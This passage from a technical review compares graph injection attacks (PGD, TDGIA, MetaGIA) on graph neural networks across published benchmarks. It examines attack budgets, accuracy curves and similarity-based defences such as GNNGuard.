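| All test nodes | ogbn-arxiv | 1,500 | 100 | 0.89% | 12.86% | 3.1 |
| 800 chosen | Computers | 100 | 150 | 0.73% | 6.10% | 18.8 |
| 800 chosen | ogbn-arxiv | 120 | 100 | 0.07% | 1.03% | 15.0 |
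| 800 chosen | Aminer | 150 | 50 | 0.02% | 0.26% | 9.4 |
| 800 chosen | Reddit | 300 | 100 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 37.5 |

Computers is a graph of 13,752 products, linked when customers often buy them together. The last column assumes that 30% of the nodes in Citeseer and Computers are targets, as in Cora. For the first ogbn-arxiv test, Chen and colleagues report 0.71% added nodes and 10.29% added edges, which would fit 1,200 injected nodes rather than the 1,500 they list.

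The tests with 800 targets add a much smaller share of nodes, but they allow far more links per target, which is why accuracy falls so low in some of them.

### The results

The table gives average accuracy over the defence models, so a lower number means a stronger attack. None of these attacks used HAO.

| Targets | Graph | No attack | PGD | MetaGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test nodes | Cora | 84.74% | 61.09% | 60.56% | 66.86% |
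| All test nodes | Citeseer | 74.10% | 54.08% | 53.72% | 52.45% |
| All test nodes | Computers | 92.25% | 61.75% | 61.75% | 66.79% |
| All test nodes | ogbn-arxiv | 70.44% | 54.23% | 53.69% | 49.73% |
| 800 chosen | Computers | 91.68% | 62.41% | 62.08% | 62.47% |
| 800 chosen | ogbn-arxiv | 70.44% | 36.70% | 28.78% | 31.68% |
| 800 chosen | Aminer | 62.39% | 26.13% | 32.78% | 32.37% |
| 800 chosen | Reddit | 95.51% | 62.72% | 60.14% | 57.97% |

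Chen and colleagues averaged ten evaluations per test, or five on Aminer and Reddit, but did not report how much the results varied. Differences of less than a point may therefore be chance. Counting only larger differences, TDGIA lowers accuracy most on Citeseer, Reddit and the first ogbn-arxiv test, MetaGIA on the second ogbn-arxiv test, and PGD on Aminer. PGD and MetaGIA are about level on Cora and in the first Computers test, where TDGIA lowers accuracy by five to six points less. All three are level in the second Computers test.

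The exact tie between PGD and MetaGIA on Computers is suspicious. Chen and colleagues list separate results for the 20 most robust models, and the two attacks never differ by more than 0.02 points, or about one target node, on any of them. Two different sets of 45,000 links are unlikely to produce such similar results on 20 models, so the two attacks probably injected nearly the same links. MetaGIA's search may have barely changed the random links it started with, or one set of results may be a copy of the other. In either case, the tie is poor evidence that random links are as effective as links chosen by gradient.

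### Results on less protected models

The averages can understate the differences between attacks because some defences lose little accuracy under any of them. On Cora, for example, eight of the 12 models that filter edges lost less than one point under each of the three attacks. Chen and colleagues don't list results for the plain GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, but the mean for the 18 unlisted models, which include these three, can be calculated from the overall average and the results for the 20 listed models.

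| Graph, all test nodes | PGD | MetaGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 18 least robust models | 46.4% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Computers, 18 least robust models | 43.1% | 43.1% | 53.3% |

On Computers, TDGIA trails by ten points on these 18 models and by almost nothing on the 20 most robust. On Citeseer, the same subtraction gives an impossible result, with the 18 least robust models more accurate on average than the 20th most robust. The published Citeseer average must therefore contain an error or cover a different set of models, which is another reason not to rely on TDGIA's 1.3-point lead there.

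Two later papers, *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2023) and *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* (2024), tested all three attacks on undefended models. Both set out to show that new kinds of GNN resist attacks, and used the undefended models for comparison. Both took their versions of the attacks from Chen and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of a plain GCN.

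| Graph | Year | No attack | PGD | MetaGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2023 | 88.31% | 35.83% | 35.84% | 33.05% |
| Cora | 2024 | 85.09% | 40.11% | 42.52% | 40.43% |
| Citeseer | 2023 | 72.63% | 30.69% | 35.86% | 21.10% |
| Citeseer | 2024 | 74.48% | 30.49% | 32.74% | 28.88% |
| Pubmed | both | 88.46% | 39.03% | 40.42% | 42.64% |
| CoauthorCS | 2023 | 93.33% | 11.02% | 15.70% | 3.61% |
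| Computers, chosen targets | 2023 | not given | 17.80% | 36.19% | 66.51% |
| Computers, all test nodes | 2024 | 91.83% | 33.43% | 34.03% | 39.83% |
| ogbn-arxiv, chosen targets | 2023 | not given | 29.76% | 37.36% | 28.43% |

Pubmed is a citation graph of medical papers, and CoauthorCS links computer scientists who have coauthored papers. The two papers report identical Pubmed results for the GCN, so these count as one experiment.

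MetaGIA was never the strongest attack on a plain GCN, although it is by far the slowest. Whether TDGIA or PGD lowers accuracy more depends heavily on the graph. In all three papers, TDGIA lowered accuracy more than PGD on Citeseer, while PGD lowered it at least as much as TDGIA on Computers. On ogbn-arxiv, TDGIA's lead over PGD was within the run-to-run variation for a GCN, but Zhao and colleagues measured a large lead on other plain models. GraphSAGE's accuracy was 25.48% under PGD and 4.78% under TDGIA, and GAT's was 52.75% under PGD and 17.76% under TDGIA.

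The order of the attacks on Cora changes from test to test. TDGIA was nearly six points behind PGD in the test by Chen and colleagues, three points ahead in 2023 and level in 2024. A result on Cora alone is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better, even though Cora is one of the most common test graphs.

Changing the defending model can also reverse the attacks' ranking on a single graph. On Citeseer in the 2024 paper, MetaGIA was the weakest attack on the GCN but the strongest on GraphBel, a network that treats message passing as a kind of diffusion. GraphBel's accuracy was 39.13% under MetaGIA and about 48% under each of the other attacks.

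More recent papers often include only one of the three attacks, and those papers can't confirm or overturn the earlier order. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) and *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), which both attack graphs whose nodes carry text, use TDGIA as a baseline but neither PGD nor MetaGIA. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) compares TDGIA with ATDGIA and AGIA, the other two attacks by Chen and colleagues. On defended models these attacks are nearly tied, scoring 0.984, 0.983 and 0.981 on Cora in the strongest attack setting.

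### Does the density of the graph explain the order?

TDGIA targets nodes with few links, so it should do better on sparse graphs. The results across all test nodes partly support this. Besides the six main graphs, Chen and colleagues attacked Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages in which neighbours usually have different labels. TDGIA was the weakest of the three attacks on both. Average accuracy on Chameleon was 41.17% under TDGIA, 33.24% under PGD and 34.38% under MetaGIA. On Squirrel, it was 29.02% under TDGIA, 26.03% under PGD and 26.09% under MetaGIA.

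These two graphs and Computers are the three densest on which Chen and colleagues attacked every test node, averaging about 28 to 76 links per node. TDGIA was the weakest attack on all three. Density can't fully explain this result, because TDGIA was also the weakest on Cora, where the average node has fewer than four links, and the strongest on Reddit, where the average is about 100.

The choice of test nodes may matter as much. Chen and colleagues used GRB's splits for most tests. According to *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics*, GRB's procedure leaves out the 5% of nodes with the fewest links, because they are easier to attack, and the 5% with the most. These splits therefore exclude some of the nodes that TDGIA would target first. The ogbn-arxiv test on all test nodes used the graph's official split instead, and TDGIA had its largest lead there,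 four points over MetaGIA. This fits the explanation, but nobody has run the same attack on both splits.

### TDGIA's ranking wastes links

TDGIA's ranking can leave out targets only if a batch has fewer links than there are targets. On Reddit, a batch has 60 new nodes with 100 links each. That makes 6,000 links for 800 targets, enough to reach every target, so the result depends on how the code distributes the extra links, which Chen and colleagues don't describe. The same is true of every test with 800 targets and of Computers in general. Among the eight main tests, the ranking can leave out targets only on Cora, Citeseer and the first ogbn-arxiv test.

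ATDGIA tests the ranking more directly because it chooses features the same way as TDGIA but favours uncertain targets and skips those whose labels have already flipped.

| Targets | Graph | PGD | TDGIA | ATDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test nodes | Cora | 61.09% | 66.86% | 61.14% |
| All test nodes | Citeseer | 54.08% | 52.45% | 49.46% |
| All test nodes | Computers | 61.75% | 66.79% | 65.07% |
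| All test nodes | ogbn-arxiv | 54.23% | 49.73% | 46.53% |
| 800 chosen | Computers | 62.41% | 62.47% | 64.66% |
| 800 chosen | ogbn-arxiv | 36.70% | 31.68% | 32.08% |
| 800 chosen | Aminer | 26.13% | 32.37% | 24.72% |
| 800 chosen | Reddit | 62.72% | 57.97% | 61.25% |

When all test nodes were targets, the new score improved the attack in all four tests and nearly closed the gap to PGD on Cora. TDGIA's poor result on Cora therefore probably comes from how it treats confidence and flipped labels, not from targeting nodes with few links. ATDGIA matched or beat PGD in every test except the two on Computers. With 800 targets, the new score made the attack much stronger on Aminer but weaker on Reddit and Computers.

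### MetaGIA may choose too few of its links

In all four tests on all test nodes, accuracy under MetaGIA was within 0.6 points of accuracy under PGD. A likely reason is that MetaGIA takes a shortcut by updating links in a limited number of batches. If every update adds a new link, the meta-gradient chooses only a sixth of the links on every graph, as it does on Cora. If the rest are random, MetaGIA is mostly the same as PGD but searches more slowly.

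AGIA's results suggest that a fuller search can help. AGIA, which uses gradients to optimise all link weights together, lowered accuracy on ogbn-arxiv to 48.86%, compared with 53.69% for MetaGIA and 54.23% for PGD. Both AGIA and MetaGIA ran inside SeqGIA on this graph, with the same preselection of vulnerable targets, so the preselection alone can't explain AGIA's lead over MetaGIA. But on Cora, Citeseer and Computers, AGIA lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point more than PGD, and on Citeseer it did slightly worse than PGD.

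The shortcut doesn't explain Aminer, where MetaGIA was almost seven points weaker than random placement. Fitting the links too closely to the surrogate doesn't explain it either, because such links should still work on models similar to the surrogate, and MetaGIA's didn't. A GCN with layer normalisation before and between its layers was 38.17% accurate under MetaGIA and 22.65% under PGD. A GAT with the same protection was 38.40% accurate under MetaGIA and 17.00% under PGD. MetaGIA did more damage than PGD only on some of the models that filter edges, and its failure on the other models remains unexplained.

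MetaGIA's lead on ogbn-arxiv with 800 targets also depends on the type of model. A GAT with layer normalisation was 16.00% accurate under MetaGIA and 36.34% under PGD, but for most of the listed GCN variants, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than two points.

In the results for individual models on ogbn-arxiv, Aminer and Reddit, the labels for TDGIA, ATDGIA and AGIA appear to be mixed up, because the numbers under "AGIA" match those for TDGIA in the paper's main tables. The rows for PGD and MetaGIA agree with the main tables.

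### Why TDGIA did so much better in its own paper

In the tests by Zou and colleagues, TDGIA did at least twice as much damage as any other attack they tested, including FGSM with random links, which is close to GRB's PGD. MetaGIA did not yet exist, so their results conflict with the later ones mainly on how TDGIA compares with attacks that use random links.

Different budgets probably explain much of this conflict. Both groups attacked ogbn-arxiv with up to 100 links per injected node, but Zou and colleagues injected 500 nodes, while Chen and colleagues injected 1,500.

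| Test on ogbn-arxiv | Injected nodes | Drop with random links | Drop with TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,500 | 16.2 points | 20.7 points |

The larger budget made the accuracy drop from random links six times as large, but TDGIA's only 1.6 times as large. This is plausible because wasting links on targets that won't flip matters less when the attacker has many links, since even random ones will flip plenty of targets by chance.

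The same pattern is stronger on Aminer. When Zheng and colleagues attacked all its test nodes with fewer than one link per target, TDGIA lowered the plain average accuracy of the ten most robust models by 5.8 points, while PGD lowered it by only 0.8. When Chen and colleagues allowed more than nine links per target on the same graph, PGD lowered accuracy by six points more than TDGIA did.

But TDGIA doesn't always do better when links are scarce. It lost to PGD on Cora with 1.5 links per target and won on Reddit with 37.5.

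Other differences between the experiments make it hard to isolate the effect of the budget. Zou and colleagues used a surrogate with layer normalisation, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as a three-layer GCN. On ogbn-arxiv, Zou and colleagues tested seven defending models and gave the most robust ones extra weight, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged 38 models equally. The later tests also used GRB's version of TDGIA, which may be weaker than the original because it mixes targets from different classes. Running the original TDGIA and PGD with one surrogate, one set of targets and several budgets would separate the budget's effect from these other differences.

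## How does accuracy fall as injected nodes and edges increase?

Accuracy usually falls steeply over the first few injected edges per target and then levels off. Two published tests seem to disagree about this, but they covered different ranges. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they injected more nodes, up to about four injected edges per target. In *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy hardly changed over a range that probably started at about nine edges per target.

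### Why the share of injected nodes is a poor measure

Zou and colleagues describe the 500 papers they inject into the KDD-CUP graph as 1% of the number of targets. But with 100 links each, these papers can add as many edges as there are targets.

The gap between the node share and the edge share depends on how densely the original graph is connected. If each injected node has $d$ links and the average existing node has $\bar k$, then

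$$\text{added edges (\%)} = \text{added nodes (\%)} \times \frac{2d}{\bar k}.$$

Chen and colleagues injected 60 nodes with 20 edges each into Cora, where the average node has 3.84 edges. This increased the number of nodes by 2.24% and the number of edges by 23.3%, so the percentage increase in edges was about 10.4 times the increase in nodes. This ratio is even larger in some of the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

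| Graph | Tested by | Injected nodes × links | Added nodes | Added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-CUP | Zou and colleagues | 500 × 100 | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| Reddit | Zou and colleagues | 500 × 100 | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| Cora | Chen and colleagues | 60 × 20 | 2.24% | 23.3% |
| Pubmed | Zhao and colleagues | 200 × 100 | 1.0% | 45% |
| CoauthorCS | Zhao and colleagues | 300 × 150 | 1.6% | 55% |

The attack on Pubmed is less than half the size of the one on Cora when measured by nodes, but almost twice as large when measured by edges.

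The edge share can also be misleading, because an attacker may concentrate the edges on a few targets. Chen and colleagues' attack on 800 Reddit posts increased the number of edges by only 0.26%, but added 37.5 edges per target. Edges per target is therefore the most useful single number for comparing budgets. Calculating it from the raw counts is safer than relying on published percentages, which don't always match those counts.

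### Up to four edges per target

Zou and colleagues increased the number of injected nodes to 2,000 on both ogbn-arxiv and the KDD-CUP graph. Under TDGIA, the accuracy of every defending model kept falling throughout. With 2,000 nodes, several models, including GraphSAGE, SGCN and APPNP, were less than 10% accurate.

These 2,000 nodes are equal to only about 1.2% of the nodes in ogbn-arxiv. But at 100 edges each, they add 200,000 edges, which is 17% of the original number and 4.1 per target node.

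The published averages suggest that accuracy fell at least as fast after the first 500 injected nodes as before. With 500 nodes on ogbn-arxiv, the seven defending models were 57.0% accurate on average, and the four least robust averaged about 55%. Those 500 nodes had lowered the average across all seven by 13.9 points, or 2.8 points per 100 nodes. A model that then fell from 55% to below 10% over the next 1,500 nodes lost at least 3 points per 100. This is a rough estimate, because Zou and colleagues don't specify which of the two graphs the 10% figure refers to.

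The KDD-CUP sweep used the same seven types of GNN as the ogbn-arxiv sweep, not the twelve contest defences from the main experiment, so it doesn't show that 2,000 nodes would defeat the best contest entries.

With 500 injected nodes on ogbn-arxiv, TDGIA reduced weighted accuracy by 10.1 points more than FGSM with random links did. Zou and colleagues report a gap of more than ten points at every number of nodes, but this can't hold for very small attacks, since neither method does any damage with no nodes.

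Zou and colleagues kept the limit on links per node fixed, so adding nodes also added edges. Chen and colleagues varied the node budget and the degree budget separately. They ran attacks with and without HAO against a plain GCN and against EGuard, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. Across these budgets, HAO made the attacks stronger against EGuard and slightly weaker against the GCN, so neither effect is limited to the single budget in their main experiments.

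### From nine edges per target

Song and colleagues tested TDGIA and SPEIT, the KDD-CUP winners' attack, on eight models. They attacked only the one-third of GRB's test nodes with the fewest links. The budgets ranged from 50 nodes and 50 edges to 200 of each on Cora and Citeseer, and from 300 to 1,200 of each on Pubmed.

The paper describes the second number as the maximum number of injected edges, but it is almost certainly the maximum per injected node, as in the GRB code that Song and colleagues used. Fifty edges in total could connect injected nodes directly to at most 50 of the 268 targets on Cora. Yet accuracy fell by about 40 points for several models, so each misclassified more than 100 additional targets.

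On this reading, the smallest budget on Cora allows 2,500 edges, or 9.3 per target, while the original graph has 5,148 edges. The largest allows 40,000 edges, or 149 per target. The table gives accuracy on Cora under TDGIA.

| Model | No attack | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 150 × 150 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 76.75% | 39.78% | 34.24% | 38.34% | 38.34% |
| GIN | 76.79% | 39.63% | 37.03% | 35.82% | 36.19% |
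| GAT | 79.74% | 35.64% | 36.94% | 39.74% | 46.74% |
| RobustGCN | 81.34% | 53.28% | 54.11% | 52.43% | 48.88% |
| APPNP | 83.06% | 60.52% | 62.50% | 61.37% | 61.10% |
| GCNSVD | 69.28% | 40.77% | 42.29% | 11.94% | 11.94% |
| Beltrami | 75.93% | 62.84% | 62.44% | 64.18% | 61.48% |
| GNNGuard | 79.44% | 78.92% | 77.99% | 79.39% | 80.78% |

GCNSVD simplifies the table of links to remove unusual ones before classifying. Beltrami is Song and colleagues' own model, which treats message passing as a kind of diffusion. GNNGuard is an edge filter like EGuard.

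For most of these models, nearly all of the drop in accuracy occurs at the smallest budget. GCNSVD is the clear exception, as its accuracy falls another 30 points between the second and third budgets.

Song and colleagues' results show only that accuracy had stopped falling by about nine edges per target. They conclude that the number of injected nodes and edges has little effect on robustness, because injection leaves the original graph unchanged. This explanation doesn't work, because the smallest attack also left the original graph unchanged and still lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by 37 points.

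A model that averages over neighbours should level off in this way. If a target has three links of its own and the model also counts the target itself, $m$ injected neighbours have a combined weight of

$$\frac{m}{m+4}.$$

Injected neighbours make up 70% of the average when there are 9.3 of them, 90% when there are 37 and 97% when there are 149. The first nine or so already make up most of the average, so the next 140 add little.

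### Between zero and nine

A smaller experiment by Song and colleagues covers the missing small budgets. They attacked Citeseer with SPEIT, starting from 10 injected nodes with 10 links each. SPEIT isn't one of the three attacks compared here, but these are the most detailed published figures for budgets this small. The last two rows come from their larger sweep on the same graph. The number of edges per target assumes 319 targets, a tenth of the graph's nodes.

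| Injected nodes × links | Edges per target | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.81% | 70.75% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.3 | 60.56% | 68.65% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.7 | 62.01% | 66.52% |
| 20 × 20 | 1.3 | 45.52% | 59.87% |
| 25 × 25 | 2.0 | 30.34% | 56.11% |
| 30 × 30 | 2.8 | 31.16% | 56.05% |
| 40 × 40 | 5.0 | 36.11% | 38.50% |
| 50 × 50 | 7.8 | 26.00% | 22.19% |
| 100 × 100 | 31 | 19.12% | 20.53% |
| 200 × 200 | 125 | 19.12% | 17.71% |

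GAT lost 32 points of accuracy between 0.7 and 2.0 edges per target, and much less after that. APPNP was still 56% accurate at 2.8 edges per target, then lost 34 points by 7.8. APPNP would therefore look far more robust than GAT in a test at two edges per target, but no more robust at eight. The small rises in GAT's accuracy are well within the variation between runs, which reached 14 points.

### The curve that random placement should produce

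For PGD, the random placement of injected edges partly explains how accuracy falls as the budget grows. If targets receive $m$ injected edges each on average, the number per target roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about $e^{-m}$ of targets receive none. The same distribution gives the share that receive at least two or three.

| Average edges per target | At least one | At least two | At least three |
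|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

If one injected edge is enough to change a target's predicted class, accuracy falls fastest at the start, and each further edge does less damage. If a target needs three edges, as in the earlier worked example, accuracy barely falls until the attack has injected an average of half an edge per target, and it falls fastest at about two. A GNN that takes more injected neighbours per target to mislead should therefore have an accuracy curve that starts flat, as APPNP's does under SPEIT.

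This calculation ignores indirect effects and assumes that all targets are equally hard to flip. It also assumes that an injected node's features keep their full effect however many targets it has. Real curves should be less regular, but the calculation explains why doubling a small budget can more than double the damage and why doubling a large one may do no further damage.

TDGIA should reduce accuracy more with its first injected nodes and edges than with later ones, because it starts with the targets that are easiest to flip. Zheng and colleagues tested TDGIA on Reddit against the ten most robust models and measured an average accuracy of 81.62% for the group of targets with the fewest links and 97.04% for the group with the most. After flipping the first group, an attacker needs many more edges for each post in the second.

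### Where the fall stops

Cora has seven classes, so random guessing would classify about 14% of its papers correctly. Most of the accuracies in Song and colleagues' sweep stay well above that. Under SPEIT, GraphSAGE and GIN were both 35.82% accurate at all four budgets, with almost no variation between runs. RobustGCN was also 35.82% accurate from the second budget onward.

An accuracy of 35.82% means that 96 of the 268 target papers were classified correctly. The models probably assigned every target to the same class, which was the right one for those 96. GCNSVD's accuracy of 11.94% under TDGIA is 32 papers, which would fit the model assigning every target to a smaller class. On Citeseer, an accuracy of 19.75% also appears repeatedly, which is 63 of 319 papers.

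The same explanation accounts for some results that vary widely. At the largest Cora budget under SPEIT, GAT's accuracy averaged 29.85%, with a standard deviation of 11.94 points. Four runs at 35.82% and one at 5.97% (16 papers classified correctly) would give exactly these figures. The apparent fall from 35.82% to 29.85% would then come from one run in which the model chose a rarer class, not from a generally stronger attack.

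Too many injected neighbours naturally cause a collapse like this. Once they dominate every target's average, all targets receive nearly the same message and get the same predicted label. That label is correct for papers that really belong to the predicted class, and the attacker would have to send those papers a different message, not more copies of the same one, to change it.

Neither chance nor the size of a class is a strict lower limit on accuracy, though. When Song and colleagues let TDGIA attack GAT directly, without a surrogate, accuracy on Cora fell to 7.99%. The attack found features that also made the model misclassify papers in the class it predicted most often.

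The number of classes may also help explain why accuracy fell so much lower in Zou and colleagues' sweep. Ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes and the KDD-CUP graph has 18, so a model that puts every paper in one class could easily be right for fewer than 10% of them. This is a guess, because nobody has published the predicted labels.

A defender can also limit the loss of accuracy by using a network that ignores edges and classifies nodes only by their features, because its accuracy stays the same however many nodes the attacker injects. In seven of Chen and colleagues' eight main tests, the defending models' average accuracy under PGD was lower than that of a features-only network. On Computers, with all test nodes as targets, the defending models averaged 61.75%, compared with 84.14% for the features-only network. The exception was the first ogbn-arxiv test, where the defending models averaged 54.23%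 under attack and the features-only network reached 52.49%.

A defender who noticed an attack of this size could therefore classify nodes more accurately by ignoring the graph. A larger budget would harm only a defender who kept using the injected edges.

### Larger budgets for all three attacks

Zhao and colleagues varied the budgets of PGD, TDGIA and MetaGIA in the same experiment to test two models of their own, HANG and HANG-quad. HANG updates node features using equations from mechanics that keep an energy-like quantity constant. HANG-quad adds a condition meant to keep the effects of small disturbances small. At the usual Cora budget of 60 injected nodes with 20 edges each, both models resisted all three attacks.

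| Model | No attack | PGD | TDGIA | MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.13% | 78.37% | 79.76% | 77.48% |
| HANG-quad | 79.68% | 79.05% | 79.54% | 78.28% |

HANG-quad looks nearly immune here, losing at most 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues then tested budgets from 80 nodes with 40 links each to 200 nodes with 160 links each. The smallest allows 3,200 edges, 2.7 times the usual Cora budget. HANG remained accurate throughout, but HANG-quad lost its robustness to PGD and MetaGIA at the larger budgets. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added condition helps only against small attacks.

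A test at the usual budget alone would not have shown this. HANG-quad was slightly more accurate than HANG under PGD and MetaGIA at that budget, so it could have seemed the better choice for a defender who expected attacks.

*Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* also covers all three attacks, but its main experiments use one injection budget per graph. Only Metattack varies in strength, changing between 5% and 25% of the existing links before training. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell at every step, from 83.50% without an attack to 47.53% at 25%, with the largest drop at the last step. That result doesn't apply to injection at test time.

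### Why a larger budget may not help a transferred attack

In all these sweeps, the attacker optimised the injected nodes against a surrogate model, so extra nodes may mislead the surrogate more without doing more harm to the target. Some of these studies also ran white-box attacks, which need no surrogate. The table compares the two kinds of attack under TDGIA.

| Graph and model | Tested by | No attack | With a surrogate | White-box |
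|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GAT | Zhao and colleagues | 87.58% | 39.39% | 4.81% |
| Cora, GRAND | Zhao and colleagues | 87.53% | 41.77% | 14.72% |
| Computers, GraphCON | *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* | 91.30% | 68.70% | 4.33% |
| Citeseer, APPNP | Song and colleagues | 70.75% | 54.48% | 25.70% |
| Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Song and colleagues | 89.22% | 60.40% | 44.85% |
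| Pubmed, APPNP | Song and colleagues | 77.50% | 77.45% | 77.32% |

GRAND models message passing as the spread of heat, and GraphCON models nodes as connected oscillators. Both differ considerably from the GCN surrogate.

For APPNP on Citeseer, white-box access to the target model lowered accuracy much more than a larger budget did. When the attack used a surrogate, increasing the budget from 50 × 50 to 200 × 200 allowed 16 times as many edges but lowered accuracy only from 54.48% to 51.72%. White-box access lowered it to 25.70%, so the model had weaknesses that the surrogate-based attack missed even with the extra edges.

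On Pubmed, RobustGCN, GIN and APPNP lost almost no accuracy at any budget. Poor transfer doesn't explain these flat curves, because white-box attacks barely affected the models either. Their accuracy without an attack was 75% to 78%, well below GraphSAGE's 89%, so they may have learned to use the links less. Song and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In a few cases, accuracy was higher at the larger budget. Under TDGIA on Pubmed, GAT's accuracy rose from 39.78% with 300 injected nodes to 57.16% with 1,200, and GraphSAGE's rose from 60.40% to 71.72%. Chance may explain part of these increases, because the runs varied by more than ten points at the larger budget and neither curve rose steadily.

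TDGIA's smooth loss may also explain some of this, because it provides no gradient for targets that the surrogate already gets badly wrong. With a very large budget, the first batch of injected nodes may push every target past that point. The features of later batches would then stay at their random starting values. Up to 80% of the injected nodes would carry noise, which would dilute the harmful message from the first batch.

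PGD and MetaGIA shouldn't have this problem, because they use the ordinary log loss. Chen and colleagues' version of PGD can stop early, but on Cora it runs long enough for a feature to reach its limit first. If only TDGIA has the problem, that would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that larger budgets broke HANG-quad under PGD and MetaGIA, since they don't mention TDGIA there. Recording the surrogate's loss after each of TDGIA's batches would show whether the features in later batches are still being learned.

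## What changes when the defender ignores edges between dissimilar nodes?

On Cora, PGD, TDGIA and MetaGIA do almost no damage to the best defenders that ignore edges between dissimilar nodes. All three attacks give injected nodes features unlike those of their targets, which makes the new edges easy to spot. But if the attacker adds a similarity term to the loss, the same defenders become less accurate than a network that uses no edges.

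Chen and colleagues call these models homophily defenders, after the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other.

### Measuring homophily

Homophily can refer to labels or to features. Chen and colleagues use features, because the attacker doesn't know all the labels. They define the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j\,d_u}}\,X_j.$$

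Here $X_u$ holds the node's features, $d_u$ is its degree, and $r_u$ is the sum of its neighbours' features with the weights that a GCN would use. The function sim is usually cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so $d_u$ has no effect on the result, but neighbours with few links count more than those with many.

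Suppose a biology paper has features (0.8, −0.2) and two neighbours with features (0.7, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.2). If both neighbours have the same number of links, the paper's homophily is 0.95. Adding a fake neighbour with features (−1, 1) and that same number of links lowers it to 0.02.

A simpler measure compares the two ends of each edge. Chen and colleagues prefer the node version for their attack because it accounts for node degrees, as a GNN does, but most of the defences below test individual edges.

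### Why optimised features stand out

A model learns to recognize biology papers from real examples. To push a target away from that class, the attacker moves the fake paper's features away from those typical of biology papers, which usually makes them less like the target's.

In the earlier PGD example, a paper with features $(x_1, x_2)$ added $2x_1 - x_2$ to the score for biology. Here the target is the biology paper above, and the attack starts with a fake paper at (0.3, 0.1) and changes each feature by 0.2 per step.

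| Steps | Fake paper's features | Contribution to biology score | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.7 | −0.43 |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | −3.0 | −0.86 |

A defender that drops edges with a similarity of 0.1 or less would remove this edge after the first step, just as it becomes harmful, so the later steps would be wasted.

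Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions each PGD step lowers the similarity between the injected node and its target or leaves it unchanged. Their Theorem 2 uses this result to compare injection with modification. It assumes the following:

- The attacker starts from a modification attack that only adds edges, and replaces each added edge with a new node between its two ends.
- The surrogate is a linear GNN trained on at least one node from each class, and the attacker optimises the new features with PGD.
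- The graph has no isolated nodes, and every genuine node's features reveal its class exactly. With $C$ classes, the entry for the node's own class is 1 and all others are $-1/(C-1)$.
- The defender removes every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity on any genuine edge.

Under these conditions, the injection attack does no more damage than the modification attack it was derived from. This reverses the ranking in Theorem 1, which applies when there is no defence.

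Under the theorem's idealized features, any two nodes from different classes have a similarity of exactly $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest of any pair. The defender therefore removes every edge between classes, including the modification attack's edges and any genuine ones. For these edges, which do the most harm, the theorem shows only that injection and modification are equally effective. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, where features are less regular, injection did little or no damage to homophily defenders, while modification still changed some predictions.

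The proof also assumes that the injected edge is unlikely to survive the filter, because the attacker would keep optimising and lower the similarity further. But an attacker who knows about such filters can stop optimising while the similarity is still high enough for the edge to survive.

### GNNGuard and its faster variants

The best-known homophily defender is GNNGuard. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed it to protect almost any GNN against changes to the links in its training data. In each layer, it works as follows:

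1. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current vectors of every two linked nodes.
2. Turn the similarities into weights. With $n$ neighbours, a node's own vector gets weight $1/(n+1)$, and the neighbours share the rest in proportion to their similarity.
3. Set the weight to zero for edges that fall below a threshold. A small learned function makes this decision from the edge's weights in both directions.
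4. Mix the result with the previous layer's weights, so that the set of active edges doesn't change too abruptly.

Suppose a paper's three neighbours have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Its own vector gets a weight of 0.25, and the neighbours' vectors get 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. A plain average would give all four vectors a weight of 0.25.

GNNGuard's released code compares all pairs of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote two variants that compare only nodes joined by an edge. EGuard keeps GNNGuard's general scheme but applies a threshold directly to the similarity. RGAT compares the original features instead of each layer's vectors, gives equal weight to every neighbour that passes the threshold, and adds layer normalisation. On Cora, both variants train about 30 times as fast as GNNGuard.

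The threshold is usually 0.1, with 0.15 or 0.2 for some models and graphs. Chen and colleagues chose it by running PGD and looking for a value that worked well both with and without the attack. The results under PGD therefore somewhat overstate how well the defenders perform.

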